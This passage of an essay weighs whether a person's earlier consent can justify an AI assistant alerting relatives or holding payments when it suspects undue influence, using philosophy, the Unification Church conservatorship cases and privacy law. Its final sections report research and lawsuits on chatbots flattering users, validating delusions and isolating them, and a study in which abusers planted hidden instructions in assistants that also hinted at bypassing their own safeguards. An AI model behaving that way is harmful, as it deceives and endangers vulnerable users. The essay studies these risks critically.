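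Ruth could give the same kind of verdict if she discovered that her gardening friend was a fraud. But if he changed her values, and the change lasted, she might never be able to judge the hold as the Brooklyn woman could. A year later, she would still be judging it by the values that had made her object to it. Franklin-Hall mentions that a person's values may need to be free from manipulation before they carry authority, but he sets the matter aside.

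## When the later self is competent but has new values

Suppose a year has passed and Ruth is in love with the man from the gardening forum. He has courted her patiently, praised her judgment, and remarked after each of her niece's calls that some relatives only care about the will. Now she wants to give him $50,000 toward a house they will share. She can explain the gift, its risks and her reasons as clearly as her lawyer could. He chose her for her savings, but only he knows that, and he has told her no lie that anyone could check. She also wants her assistant to stop watching for undue influence.

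Her earlier consent now runs into a dilemma:

1. When Ruth objects to the arrangement, she either has decision-making capacity or lacks it.
2. If she lacks it, the law may already let others protect her, so her earlier consent adds little.
3. If she has it, her objection normally prevails, so her earlier consent fails just when she needs it.
4. Therefore, the consent is either mostly unnecessary or powerless.

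The consent still has some use under the second step. P's directive helps his clinicians treat him sooner and in the way he prefers, and if Ruth developed dementia, a court would learn from her document whom she trusts. But manipulation doesn't always damage capacity, so the third step matters more to her. Courts can sometimes undo a gift that a competent person made under undue influence, but somebody has to sue, and by then the suitor may have spent the money. And if he has permanently changed her values, she may never regret the gift.

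Anyone who thinks the consent should still count has to find a flaw in the third step. They might argue that Ruth's niece still owes something to Ruth as she was when she signed the document, that Ruth's new values are not really her own, or that what she agreed to is so mild that it can continue despite her objection.

### The Russian nobleman

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in a few years. As a socialist, he intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will automatically give the land away, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle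 age he becomes cynical and asks her to revoke the document.

Parfit observes that people of sound mind can normally release others from promises made to them, whatever the promise was. We make an exception when addiction, pain or extraordinary temptation clouds their judgment, which is why Ulysses's crew could ignore his signals. But nothing clouds the nobleman's judgment. His wife can consider herself bound only if the man who wants to release her is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to. Parfit's argument that she can think this goes roughly as follows:

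1. Only the person who received a promise can waive it.
2. What matters in being the same person over time is psychological connection, through things like memories, intentions and lasting character traits, and this can be strong or weak.
3. The young man's ideals were so central to him that the cynic who has lost them is only his later self.
4. Therefore, the cynic cannot release her.

Parfit means more by "later self" than a person who has changed their mind. He compares a life to a country's history, which we may divide into the Russian Empire and the Soviet Union if that describes it more accurately. He says this view of identity makes such conclusions more plausible but does not prove them.

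Ruth's niece could reason the same way. She promised her aunt to call if the assistant ever warned her, and she might feel that the woman now telling her not to bother cannot release her from that promise.

The argument is much weaker as a defense of keeping Ruth's money from her. Parfit accepts that people can plausibly bind only their present selves, even if they try to promise for all their later ones. The young nobleman can bind his wife, but it is less clear how he can bind the cynic, who will own the land. If the two are different selves, the young man is giving away someone else's estate. Likewise, the earlier Ruth could get a promise from her niece, but on this view she had no obvious right to dispose of the later Ruth's savings.

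The argument also doesn't depend on why the nobleman's values changed. He simply grew older, and nobody manipulated him. Nor does it depend on which way they changed. Suppose a young landowner fears he will become a socialist and makes his wife promise never to let him give anything away. If his opinions were as central to him as the nobleman's were, she would be just as bound by her promise. Ruth, however, wanted protection only against changes that somebody had engineered.

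Ruth has also probably not changed enough. She remembers her childhood, still likes giving presents and still loves her garden. She no longer trusts her niece, and she now has a man she adores. Those are large changes, but many people go through something similar when they remarry, and we do not usually conclude that the person who made promises to old friends no longer exists.

### Love as a transformative experience

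The philosopher L. A. Paul's work gives a reason to trust the earlier self less. Friedman (2015) quotes her definitions of two kinds of transformative experience in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it substantially revises their core preferences or their sense of who they are. Falling in love can be both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*.

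When Ruth wrote that it would be unlike her to let a new friend help with her will, she did not know what it would be like to love this man. People deciding whether to have children are also judging a life they have not lived. If we think the later Ruth knows something important that the earlier Ruth could not, her old values hardly deserve extra weight.

Ruth learns from loving her suitor what it is like to share a life with him, but not why he chose her, and being in love may make her less inclined to ask. The earlier Ruth therefore had little standing to decide whom the later Ruth should love, but she knew enough to want somebody to check the facts.

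Paul's work also counts against relying on the later self. A common standard for laws and policies that try to influence people's choices is whether those people end up better off in their own judgment. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that this standard gives no unique answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy with their choices either way. Ruth might marry her suitor and be glad that nobody stopped her, but she might have been equally glad if her niece had talked her out of it in the first month.

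The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had already described this problem in *Big Decisions* (2006). She was told of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child and became boring in the same way, but he was happy. She calls him Old Person before the change and New Person after it. Old Person did not want New Person's preferences, but New Person seemed to approve of having them. She asks, "Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" when she considers whether he chose rightly.

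Asking which preferences the man wants to have, as some philosophers would, does not settle the conflict, because his preferences about his preferences changed too. Ruth's suitor has changed hers in the same way. She used to hope she would never come to doubt her niece, and now she is relieved that she trusts her niece less easily. Ullmann-Margalit's example gives us no reason to favor either the earlier or the later Ruth just because she approves of her own preferences.

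Her title also mentions drifting, in which people make a life-changing decision through many small steps without ever facing it as a whole. This fits Ruth better than the case of the man who decided to have a child. She agreed to a phone call, a loan for a car and a weekend away, and nobody asked her whether she wanted to become a different sort of person. An advance agreement can help here even if the earlier self has no special authority, because a hold on a $50,000 payment at least makes her stop and consider where the small steps have led.

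### How much weight a past self deserves

We often side with the earlier self when someone gives in to temptation. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media at 1 p.m. He knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for half an hour, and that afterwards he will wish he had left after five minutes. An app that logs him off gives him what he wants both before and after the temptation. Becoming a parent is different because the new preferences last. Ruth's love may last as well, so she may never again agree with her earlier self who signed the document.

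One response is to stick to whatever plan seemed best at the start. Pettigrew objects that this would tie people for life to the first complete plan they made, and he sees no reason to give the past so much control. He prefers to treat a person as something like a group made up of that person's selves at different times. On his view, the self who has to decide should take a weighted average of what all of them value. Pettigrew says in *Choosing for Changing Selves I* that he wrote a book about this after a long time deciding whether to adopt a child.

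A simplified version with two selves shows how this would work for Ruth. Let *w* be the weight given to the earlier self, from 0 to 1, and 1 − *w* the weight given to the later one. If stopping the gift is worth *b* to the earlier self and costs the later self *c*, then stopping it is better overall when *wb* is greater than (1 − *w*)*c*, or:

*w* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose that stopping the gift is a gain of 60 for the earlier Ruth and a loss of 40 for the later one. Stopping it is then better if the earlier self has more than 40% of the weight. But a skilled suitor can make her want the gift more, and the more he does, the more weight her old values need to justify stopping it. If stopping it would be a loss of 90 for the later Ruth, the earlier self needs more than 60%.

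The weights could correct for this, but Pettigrew leaves open how to set them, and his suggestions lead to different results. He argues that past selves can deserve some weight if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. The earlier Ruth, who went without vacations for thirty years to build her savings, would then have a say in what happens to them. But he also thinks it reasonable to give more weight to selves closely connected to the present one, for example by shared values. The earlier Ruth would then lose influence as her suitor changes more of her values.

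Even if Ruth accepted a weight of 70% for her earlier self, this would be advice to the later Ruth about how to decide, not permission for her niece to do the calculation and impose the answer. Pettigrew raises a related difficulty about binding oneself. Many philosophers think that removing people's options reduces their autonomy, especially if they would have chosen those options. The earlier Ruth therefore reduces the later one's autonomy by binding her if autonomy belongs to each self, but if it belongs to the whole person, Ruth might be directing her own life. Pettigrew does not claim to know which view is right.

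In another example, the one most relevant to manipulation, Pettigrew imagines that he firmly opposes adopting a child, but his government wants him to adopt and secretly works on him with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He gives in, comes to love the child, and is happy about what the government did when he learns of it. If the only test is whether he approves afterwards, the government passes. Pettigrew (2022) returns in *Nudging for changing selves* to the problem that such people approve only because their values have changed. The way the government changed him seems wrong, and his later happiness does not excuse it.

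### Looking at how the values changed

Several philosophers therefore think that whether values are a person's own depends partly on how the person acquired them. If Ruth's suitor implanted her new loyalties, her refusal may not really be hers, and her earlier consent may still apply.

In *History and Personal Autonomy*, Mele (1993) quotes a test that John Christman proposed in 1991. Under this test, people are autonomous with respect to a desire if they paid attention to how it was developing and did not resist, or would not have resisted had they paid attention. Their lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and their reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

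Christman later relied on the idea of alienation, which favored the present wishes of the woman with dementia who enjoys her garden. According to *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a person is alienated from a trait if they feel constrained by it and firmly want to repudiate it. Someone who would not feel this way after sustained reflection can be autonomous, even if they could never give up their deepest commitments. A devout man's faith can therefore be his own even if he cannot imagine losing it.

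In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele describes two equally talented philosophers. Ann works very hard because she values philosophy above everything else, while Beth cares more about other things. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann, so he has brainwashers secretly replace Beth's values with ones like Ann's. Beth then reflects on her new values and endorses them. She and Ann now think about their work in much the same way, but Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous in this respect, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and change her own values.

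Both approaches explain what was wrong with the secret campaign to make Pettigrew adopt. They are harder to apply to Ruth and to two other invented people. Martin, 50, has joined a strict congregation, given up his old friends and promised it his savings. Its members truly believe they are saving him. Hannah, 23, grew up in a family that chose her friends, read her letters and taught her that outsiders were dangerous. At 18 she signed a document sincerely asking her assistant to tell her father if she began to drift away from the family. With help from a cousin who left earlier, she is now secretly looking for a room in another city.

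| | Would they have resisted the process? (Christman) | Did it bypass their own judgment? (Mele) | What someone would need to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's love for her suitor | Probably, if she had known why he courted her | Unclear, because he persuaded her slowly | His motives |
| Martin's faith | Probably not, if the members were open with him | Probably not, unless exhaustion stopped him from thinking | What they told him, and when |
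| Hannah's loyalty to her family at 18 | Perhaps, if her upbringing had let her question it | Unclear, because a small child has little judgment to bypass | What happened at home over many years |
| Hannah's wish to leave | Probably not | Probably not | Whether her cousin helped or pressured her |

The two tests give the same result in clear cases. If the suitor had drugged Ruth, her new devotion would not count as her own under either test. If the congregation told Martin from the start who they were and what they would expect of him, his conversion would count as his own under both, however much his brother disliked it. Neither test automatically favors the earlier self who signed the document. Hannah's document expresses values that her family taught her while discouraging her from questioning them, so she may have more right to cancel it than she had to sign it.

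They are less help with slow persuasion. Mele's brainwashers changed Beth by bypassing her judgment, but Ruth's suitor used hers, giving her reasons for a year. He was attentive when she was lonely, and she reasonably concluded from the evidence she had that he cared about her. Christman's original test seems to fit her case better, since she would have fled if she had known his plan. But the result depends on which facts we imagine her paying attention to. She noticed that he called every evening and disliked her niece, and she did not resist.

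The later version of Christman's test has a similar weakness. Suppose someone shows Ruth the suitor's private notes about her savings. If she is horrified to learn that he was deceiving her about his feelings, the discovery may free her. But she might say that he first wanted her money and has since come to love her. If she reflects on this calmly and is not alienated from her love, she passes, unless something has distorted her reflection. Her niece will be tempted to treat the forgiveness itself as proof of distortion, but then Ruth could pass only by agreeing with her niece.

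Childhood is also a problem for a test of this kind, because all parents instill values in their children before the children can evaluate those values. If that counts as implanting, hardly anyone's values are their own, but if it never counts, the test can't detect any effect Hannah's parents had on her autonomy.

Even a perfect test would need someone to apply it. Only the suitor knows his own motives. Ruth's niece loves her but already distrusts him, and Martin's brother may want the savings to stay in the family. The assistant can read messages but can't see the intentions behind them. A judge would be more impartial, but would have to piece together years of someone's private life from witnesses who had already taken sides.

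Ruth's assistant could still make some use of Christman's idea without judging her. It could show her a dated record of the past year, including the week her suitor first questioned her niece's motives and the week her Sunday calls stopped. Ruth could then do the reflecting Christman describes herself, so nobody else would have to guess her conclusion. She might shrug, as the happy parent in Pettigrew's example did, but she might also notice a pattern she had missed from week to week.

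### Parents against the Unification Church

In the 1970s, some American parents asked courts to decide whether their adult children's new religious beliefs were really their own. They applied to become conservators, who have legal authority over an adult's person or property. Parents who were appointed could take their children away from a religious group and have them "deprogrammed," or confronted with arguments against the group until they gave it up.

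The California Court of Appeal's *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977) shows the danger best. The parents of five adult members of Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church sought 30-day conservatorships in San Francisco. They relied on a law that covered anyone "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons," a phrase that would fit Ruth very well.

The parents had some reason to worry. Church members recruited people under other names and did not mention the church or Moon until later. Two former members described long days of fundraising or lectures, little sleep and a constant fear of being guilty or evil. One father testified that his daughter had once been curious about many ideas and now cared about almost nothing but the church. He thought that she had a mind of her own but that it was "controlled like someone under hypnosis."

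The experts disagreed. A psychiatrist for the parents examined each of the five for about an hour and a quarter. He reported that they were wide-eyed and childlike, with short attention spans and impaired memories, and attributed this to "coercive persuasion." A psychologist who examined them with him thought their drawings resembled those of prisoners of war who had undergone coercive persuasion, but admitted that their condition fit no category in the standard diagnostic manual. A psychologist for the members gave them three tests and found nothing wrong. A psychiatrist on the same side said what the parents' experts described was normal in religious devotion.

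The hearing lasted more than two weeks and filled almost 1,700 pages of transcript. The trial judge then granted all five conservatorships without stating which facts he thought the parents had proved. One reason he gave was that he could see "the love here of a parent for his child," and he said he did not even have to go beyond that.

The members asked the Court of Appeal to intervene. While the case was pending, the court forbade the parents to use anyone to change their children's beliefs. The members' lawyers soon accused the parents and others of breaking this order. Three of the five members then dismissed their lawyers and agreed to the conservatorships. Their former lawyers said they could not tell whether one of the three had done so freely. The court dropped the question of contempt, partly to avoid disrupting families that had probably settled down by then.

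These three changes of heart are as hard to interpret as the original conversions. The parents could say their children had recovered and were thinking for themselves, while the church could say the parents had confined three believers with people who pressured them until they gave in. A former member who ran a rehabilitation center acknowledged that staff told people undergoing deprogramming that they could not leave. If isolation and relentless argument made the conversions suspect, they should make the reversals suspect too.

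In October 1977, the California Court of Appeal set aside the orders for the two members who were still contesting them. It held that the words about artful and designing persons might have some meaning in cases about lost property, but were too vague for "the world of ideas," since everyone is exposed to persuasion all the time. It also held that the evidence did not justify the orders and that the orders violated religious freedom. To decide whether faith or coercion had changed these people, a judge would have to investigate whether their faith was valid. The state could not force treatment on a believer unless they were gravely disabled, meaning unable to provide for their own food, clothing or shelter.

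None of the five had asked in advance for this kind of help. Suppose one of them had signed a paper at 19 asking his parents to bring him home if he ever joined a cult. He would have given them permission, but a judge would still have had to decide whether the church was a cult and whether he had joined it freely. Ruth avoids some of these questions by listing events, such as payments and missed calls, that her assistant can recognize without evaluating anyone's beliefs.

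Later California law also treated money and personal freedom differently. Under an amendment that took effect in July 1977, a court could appoint a conservator for the property of adults who were substantially unable to resist fraud or undue influence. "Isolated incidents of negligence or improvidence" were not enough. A court could appoint a conservator of the person only for someone who could not meet their basic physical needs. A judge could therefore protect a convert's money because he was unable to resist undue influence, but that finding would not allow anyone to remove him from his church.

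In 1988 the California Supreme Court considered a different remedy, a lawsuit by former members. David Molko and Tracy Leal said that Unification Church recruiters had denied belonging to the church and had then used subtle psychological techniques on them. The court ruled 6 to 1 that they could take their claims to trial, as the Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting* reports. The majority held that the constitution fully protects religious beliefs, but that the state may restrict religiously motivated conduct. A jury can decide whether a recruiter lied about his identity without deciding whether his religion is true. But only people who have come to reject what happened to them are likely to sue, so this remedy would not help Ruth while she was still in love.

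### Why an alert may need less authority than a veto

The third step of the dilemma is most convincing when someone wants to override Ruth. If her niece could block the $50,000 permanently, the earlier consent would have to outweigh everything the later Ruth now wants. Neither Parfit's theory of identity nor the tests of how her values changed can show that it does. But her document asks for much less:

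1. The more of a decision others take away from the later self, the more authority the earlier consent needs.
2. An override takes the whole decision away from her, whereas an alert or a short hold leaves it with her.
3. Therefore, consent that is too weak to justify an override may still justify an alert or a short hold.

The formula from Pettigrew's approach makes this more precise. The figures below are invented, and they rest on the questionable assumption that we can compare what matters to someone at different times on a single scale.

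| Response | Value to the earlier self | Cost to the later self | Weight the earlier self needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell Ruth's niece about the payment | 30 | 5 | 14% |
| Hold the payment for ten business days | 40 | 15 | 27% |
| Refuse to send it at all | 60 | 90 | 60% |
| Tell Hannah's father that she is leaving | 30 | 100 | 77% |

Someone who thinks the earlier Ruth deserves only a third of the weight could accept the alert and the hold while rejecting the override. They would not need to know whether her love is authentic. A mistaken alert or hold would also do less damage than a mistaken override. If the suitor turns out to be devoted to her, the couple will have lost two weeks and had an awkward conversation with her niece.

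The milder powers still require some authority over the later Ruth. If she tells her assistant today not to contact her niece and it contacts the niece anyway, it is acting against the wishes of a competent adult. She can cancel the arrangement, but that takes a week, so the argument reduces the problem without removing it. During that week, her earlier decision must still have some authority over her, much as it would if she had signed a contract with a notice period.

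#### Nobody can take back a disclosure

A hold ends after ten days and leaves Ruth roughly where she was, but her niece cannot forget what the assistant told her, so in that respect an alert is harsher. For Hannah, an alert could be far worse than any delay, because her father may find her, lock up her documents or threaten the cousin. The last row of the table shows that the power to tell someone is not always weak, since its effect depends on who hears the news and what they can do with it.

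Ruth can reply that she chose her niece, who has no power over her, and that the notice leaves out her suitor's name and messages. These are good reasons to think disclosure will do her little harm. They do not help Hannah, who chose her father sincerely when she was 18. An assistant should therefore not assume an alert is the cautious option. Someone in Hannah's position would be safer with an arrangement in which the assistant talks only to her, or delays a payment without telling anyone. Under terms like Ruth's, she could also drop a contact at once, but she would have to remember the document before she started looking for a room.

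#### Relatives can apply undue influence too

Suppose the alert goes out and Ruth's niece calls in tears every evening. She tells Ruth that the suitor is a parasite, that the family is ashamed of her and that her late sister would be heartbroken. After ten days, Ruth ends the relationship. Ruth's later self has made the decision, as the argument required, but her niece used pressure and guilt to get it. The assistant has replaced one source of undue influence with another, as the deprogrammers may have done.

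The niece should meet the standard that Ruth set for her new friends. If Ruth would want a warning when a friend isolated her, pressed her or asked her to keep secrets, her niece should not do those things either. This is a better reply than saying that families argue about suitors all the time, that an honest opinion from somebody who loves Ruth is not manipulation, and that Ruth can hang up. That reply risks repeating the mistake of the trial judge in San Francisco, who treated parents' love as if it settled whether their actions were right.

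This standard could make the niece less persuasive than the suitor, who follows no rules. She could still tell Ruth what she has noticed, disagree with her and suggest that they meet him together. If none of that changes Ruth's mind, Ruth will send the money. Some readers will think that this gives up on Ruth when she most needs help. The alternative is to let her niece decide which of Ruth's attachments are real, and the conservatorship cases suggest that even a judge with two weeks of testimony could not be trusted to do that well.

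#### When a series of delays becomes a refusal

A delay leaves the decision to the later Ruth only if it ends while she can still act. During a ten-day hold, the couple might lose the house they wanted. Her assistant could also hold the $50,000, then the deposit on another house, and then the money for the wedding. Each hold would be short, but together they might prevent her from living as she wished for most of a year, which would amount to the override she had refused to grant.

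Ruth could deal with this, and with the risk of pressure from her niece, by adding another clause:

> *10. After a warning, my niece may ask me questions, tell me honestly what she thinks and help me check facts. She may not do anything that would worry her if my new friend did it. Holds on payments to the same person may not add up to more than thirty business days in a year.*

Ruth's suitor could have her ask for small sums first to use up the thirty days, then have her request the $50,000 when her assistant could no longer delay it. She might allow a longer delay for large payments, but she needs some limit if the final decision is to remain hers.

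## Coerced sign-up, other people's privacy, and an AI that is itself the influence

Ruth wrote her document freely, with a niece who wishes her well and a lawyer who spoke to her alone. Claire, another invented example, is 36 and has a husband who checks her phone. After she had been depressed for a few months, he asked her to name him as her trusted contact and to let her assistant watch for people who might take advantage of her. He said he was worried. The warning signs he suggested were money he doesn't know about, long calls with her sister, and friends he hasn't met. Claire signed because refusing would have meant another argument.

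On paper, her arrangement looks much like Ruth's. But Claire would also do everything on that list if she were planning to leave, so her assistant would report her search for help to the man she needs help against. He would not have to install spyware, and if she complained, he could point out that she had signed the agreement.

### When the contact is the one to fear

Claire's husband behaves as research on coercive control would predict. Chang and colleagues summarize that research and note that a partner who wants to know someone's location seldom gives control as the reason. He talks about love, worry or protection, which makes the control harder to recognize. Claire's husband needs only ordinary apps, because she already trusts him with her devices. Science News' *How Computer Science Can Help Abuse Survivors* (2026) describes the work of Nicola Dell, a Cornell Tech computer scientist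 who studies attackers whose intimate knowledge of their targets gets them past security precautions. A husband may know his wife's passcode and when she is asleep. A son who already pays his father's bills, and offers to be his trusted contact too, may know the same things about his father.

Survivors have begun to ask general-purpose chatbots for help, which can expose them. D'Rosario (2025), in *AI's Next Safety Test*, points out that if someone asks ChatGPT how to leave safely, the question stays in a sidebar that anyone sharing the device can open. He wants a quick-exit button that opens a neutral page and clears the session, as many domestic violence websites have, and he wants sensitive conversations left out of the searchable history unless the user chooses to keep them. Influence monitoring conflicts with these proposals, since an assistant that looks for slow changes has to keep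 months of records. According to *What should AI forget?* (2026), the people to whom an AI's memory may reveal secrets include friends and others who get into an account.

Claire's husband could also use the assistant against her. *Anticipating and Responding to Emerging Forms of Technology-facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (Kim, 2026) summarizes an experimental study of AI and coercive control. Its scenarios included using AI to harass a partner, to produce material that makes her doubt her own memory, and to give an AI hidden instructions that bias its answers to her. The researchers found that the commercial products they tested could be manipulated over several turns of conversation, and some even gave hints about how to get around their own safeguards. Logged in to Claire's account, her husband could tell the assistant that she is forgetful and that her sister is after her money, and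 it might repeat this to her for months.

At least one survivor, jessmaeve, has described something similar. In *Chapter One*, she writes that her partner began with what he called "analysis," and that everyday AI, transcripts and prompts turned his suspicion into control. This is a single account, but the control she describes required no special technology.

### Private sign-up, a witness and silent removal

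The obvious remedy is to ask Claire in private whether she wants the arrangement. An app can ask her, but it cannot tell whether her husband is reading over her shoulder or typing the answers. A witness who meets her alone, such as a lawyer, nurse or social worker, is better placed to ask whose idea the arrangement was, what would happen if she said no, and who should never receive an alert.

If Claire is frightened, she also needs an excuse to give her husband. A fixed rule that the first contact must live outside the household would provide one, because she could say the service won't accept him. He might then propose his brother, and if he has already isolated her, she may have nobody else to name.

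If nine million people enrolled and each met a witness for twenty minutes, the meetings would take three million hours, which is a year's work for about 1,700 people. A service could require witnesses only for arrangements that involve reading messages, holding payments or delaying cancellation, and rely on private sign-up and the household rule for simple alerts.

A private meeting can reveal fear but is much less likely to reveal an influence that the person sincerely accepts. At 18, Hannah would have told any witness that naming her father was her own idea. A yearly private review would at least have given her another chance to say otherwise at 19 or 20, once she had doubts.

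Claire also has to be able to leave the arrangement. Ruth can drop a contact without that person being told, because her assistant tells her other contact and her lawyer instead, but Claire has neither. If nobody were told, a manipulator could more easily get rid of an honest contact. Silence is still the better rule for people like Claire, because the harm it prevents may be violent and immediate. The service could send the notice to the witness or to a domestic violence organization she has chosen.

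Silent removal has a good chance of going unnoticed because alerts are rare. If an assistant sends a false alarm in 2% of months, a contact who is still on the list has a 94% chance of hearing nothing for three months, so her husband can't conclude much from the silence. But he can test whether he is still on the list by typing something alarming into her account and seeing if he gets an alert, or he can demand to see the settings.

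If Claire's messages show that she is afraid of him, the assistant should also be able to leave him out without being asked, as brokerages may do with a contact they suspect. She should not have to depend on this, since most of the models Chang and colleagues tested often failed to notice a boyfriend's controlling behavior.

### Friends who never agreed

Ruth can let her assistant read her messages, but other people wrote half of them. This became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI released a plug-in that lets ChatGPT on a Mac read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. Gurman's *ChatGPT can now control iMessage, raising potential Apple privacy concerns* reports OpenAI's reply that the plug-in needs the user's consent, runs locally and does not index all of someone's messages. But as Sataua (2026) points out in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, one person can hand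 over years of conversations without permission from anyone else in them. According to Centrum.cz's *Jen na vlastní riziko*, a Czech report, text used in a ChatGPT conversation joins the chat history, and OpenAI may train models on it unless the user turns this off. OpenAI has not said publicly how much of what the plug-in retrieves goes to its servers.

*Who are you?* (2026) uses the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity to explain what is wrong with this. When people share information, they rely on the norms of the setting they share it in. Someone who writes privately to Ruth has not agreed to the message going to a company with different rules on storage, training and court access. The paper proposes that messaging platforms should manage consent, as well as AI companies. A platform could notify the other person, let them refuse for a particular conversation, and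 let them withdraw permission later.

A fraudster would refuse, and Ruth's assistant would lose access to the conversation it most needs to see. It could instead send every new correspondent a notice that an AI helps Ruth with her messages and may warn her about scams. Honest friends would then know, and some fraudsters might give up. Other fraudsters would ask her to talk by phone, and a friend who wanted to confide in her about an illness might decide not to.

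#### Recording laws in the United States

Federal law generally allows recording a phone call if one participant consents, so Ruth's agreement would be enough. About a dozen states, including California, generally require everyone in a confidential conversation to consent. If her assistant transcribed her calls with a friend in California, it would need to tell the friend first, as customer service lines do.

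The law on written messages is less clear. Ruth may keep a letter and show it to an adviser, and a text she has already received is similar. But California also restricts outsiders from reading messages in transit without everyone's consent, and federal judges there have disagreed about when a software company is an outsider. Some have compared the software to a tape recorder that the customer owns, while others have asked whether the company could use the conversation for its own purposes. Under the second approach, a provider that is free to train its models on Ruth's messages is in a weaker position than one that has promised to use them only for her.

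#### Data protection in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to purely personal activities, so Ruth could reread her friend's messages as often as she liked, but a company that analyzes them for her is not exempt.

*An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) gives an example in which Alice and Bob both let their email provider analyze their mail. Alice sends Bob a message full of details about Carol, who has not agreed to the analysis. European data protection authorities took the view that the provider must still comply with the GDPR when it handles Carol's data. The GDPR is law, although the proposal they were discussing was never adopted.

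The provider of Ruth's assistant would therefore need a legal ground for assessing her gardening friend. Unlike a gambler who signs up to Gamstop, he has no contract with the provider. The provider's best argument would probably be "legitimate interests," which requires it to weigh Ruth's protection against his privacy and gives him a right to object. That ground is not enough by itself for specially protected information, such as details of someone's health, religion or sex life, which friends often write about. An assistant that watched Martin's messages from his congregation would collect mostly this kind of information. Watching only his payments would avoid much of the problem, though a donation to a church also reveals something about his faith.

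### What a wrong suspicion costs the friend

Counting false alarms per user understates how many people an assistant may wrongly flag. Suppose it assesses everyone who writes to its 100,000 users, and each user has 30 correspondents. That is three million people, almost none of whom have agreed to this. If 200 of them are manipulators and the detector has the 2.7% false alarm rate that Adnan and colleagues measured, it will wrongly flag about 81,000 people, or more than 400 for every manipulator it catches. Old friends would probably raise fewer false alarms than the strangers in that test, but even a tenth of that rate would wrongly flag about 8,100 people.

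Suppose Ruth's gardening friend really needs $2,500 for his car. A ten-day hold might make him miss shifts at work. Her niece may be cold to him for years, and he cannot defend himself because nobody tells him why. It would be worse if the provider gave him a suspicion score and used it in other people's accounts. Sharing suspicions could expose a man who is courting six women at once, but a mistaken suspicion would also count against an innocent man in those accounts. A provider should share only facts that someone can check, such as a stolen profile photograph.

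Ruth's list already protects her friends to some extent, because it concerns her own payments and habits, not their characters. The assistant could also replace names in its records with labels like "friend 7," so that it could still tell that three payments went to one man. It could do the analysis on Ruth's own computer. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this kind of local processing, but adds that it does not remove the need for consent. Ruth could write:

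> *11. My assistant will not keep a file or a score on any of my friends, or share a suspicion with anyone my document does not name. If a warning turns out to be wrong, it will tell my niece so and delete what it stored about that person. I may show my friend the notice.*

None of this hides him from her niece, who will probably work out which friend has a broken car.

### When the assistant is the new friend

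The assistant that watches for other people's influence on Ruth may itself be what is changing her, as ChatGPT may have been for the student who developed mania while writing his thesis. People in her position talk to their assistants every day, and an assistant is always available, will keep discussing the same subject and is usually encouraging.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest look at how this happens. It examines 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. An AI model labeled the messages, and in a sample checked by the researchers, it agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered the users or endorsed their ideas. This category also included dismissing evidence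 against a user's beliefs and claiming to understand the user as nobody else did. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Conversations continued more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others.

Some of this matches Ruth's description of a manipulator. But all 19 people had suffered harm, so the study cannot show how many users have similar conversations without being harmed. It is also unclear whether romance prolonged the conversations or people already absorbed in them turned to romance.

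*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 reports that users, relatives and others had sent to a support group. The clinicians who read them found signs of delusions in 102, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Isolation appeared in 57% of all reports and relationship breakdown in 33%. The accounts were unverified and came from people who wanted to report harm. Morrin and colleagues say the reports don't show how common such harm is or that chatbots caused it.

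About 60% of the reports from relatives and other observers described a loss of insight, compared with 22% of the reports from users themselves. The observers may have reported more severe cases, but people who have lost insight are also less able to notice the loss, which is a reason to have a trusted contact outside the conversation.

Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, though for outcomes much milder than delusion. Morrin and colleagues cite one that Myra Cheng and others published in *Science* in 2026, which found that sycophantic AI made people less inclined to act considerately toward others and more dependent on the AI. Those effects might be enough to keep Ruth from calling her niece after a quarrel.

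Some models respond to delusional users much worse than others do. The Insider's Russian-language report *ChatGPT помог женщине с эпилепсией тайно от врача отказаться от лекарства* describes an April 2026 study by researchers in New York and London. In the study, GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini tended to support users' delusional ideas, even when users asked about giving up psychiatric medication, whereas Claude and GPT-5.2 interrupted such conversations and recommended getting help. The companies behind these models have all since released newer ones. Testing them well is difficult because, according to *DelusionEval* (2026), general chat datasets do not capture the long conversations that vulnerable people have.

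#### What the lawsuits allege

Lawsuits against OpenAI describe far more serious harm, but they present one side's account.

LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the boy's first question to ChatGPT about Stoicism was whether it was a cult. His parents allege that over the next three months the chatbot steered him toward nihilism, and that it warned nobody when he asked about suicide. If their account is right, he was worried about undue influence and sought advice from the same chatbot that went on to influence him.

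Another family alleges that ChatGPT helped their daughter, who had epilepsy, stop taking her medication and hide this from her doctors, whom it treated as obstacles. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used an early version of ChatGPT. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Dupré, 2026) describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed an Alabama woman's religious delusions before she took her own life. Outside the courts, Futurism has reported that ChatGPT turned several users against the people supporting them.

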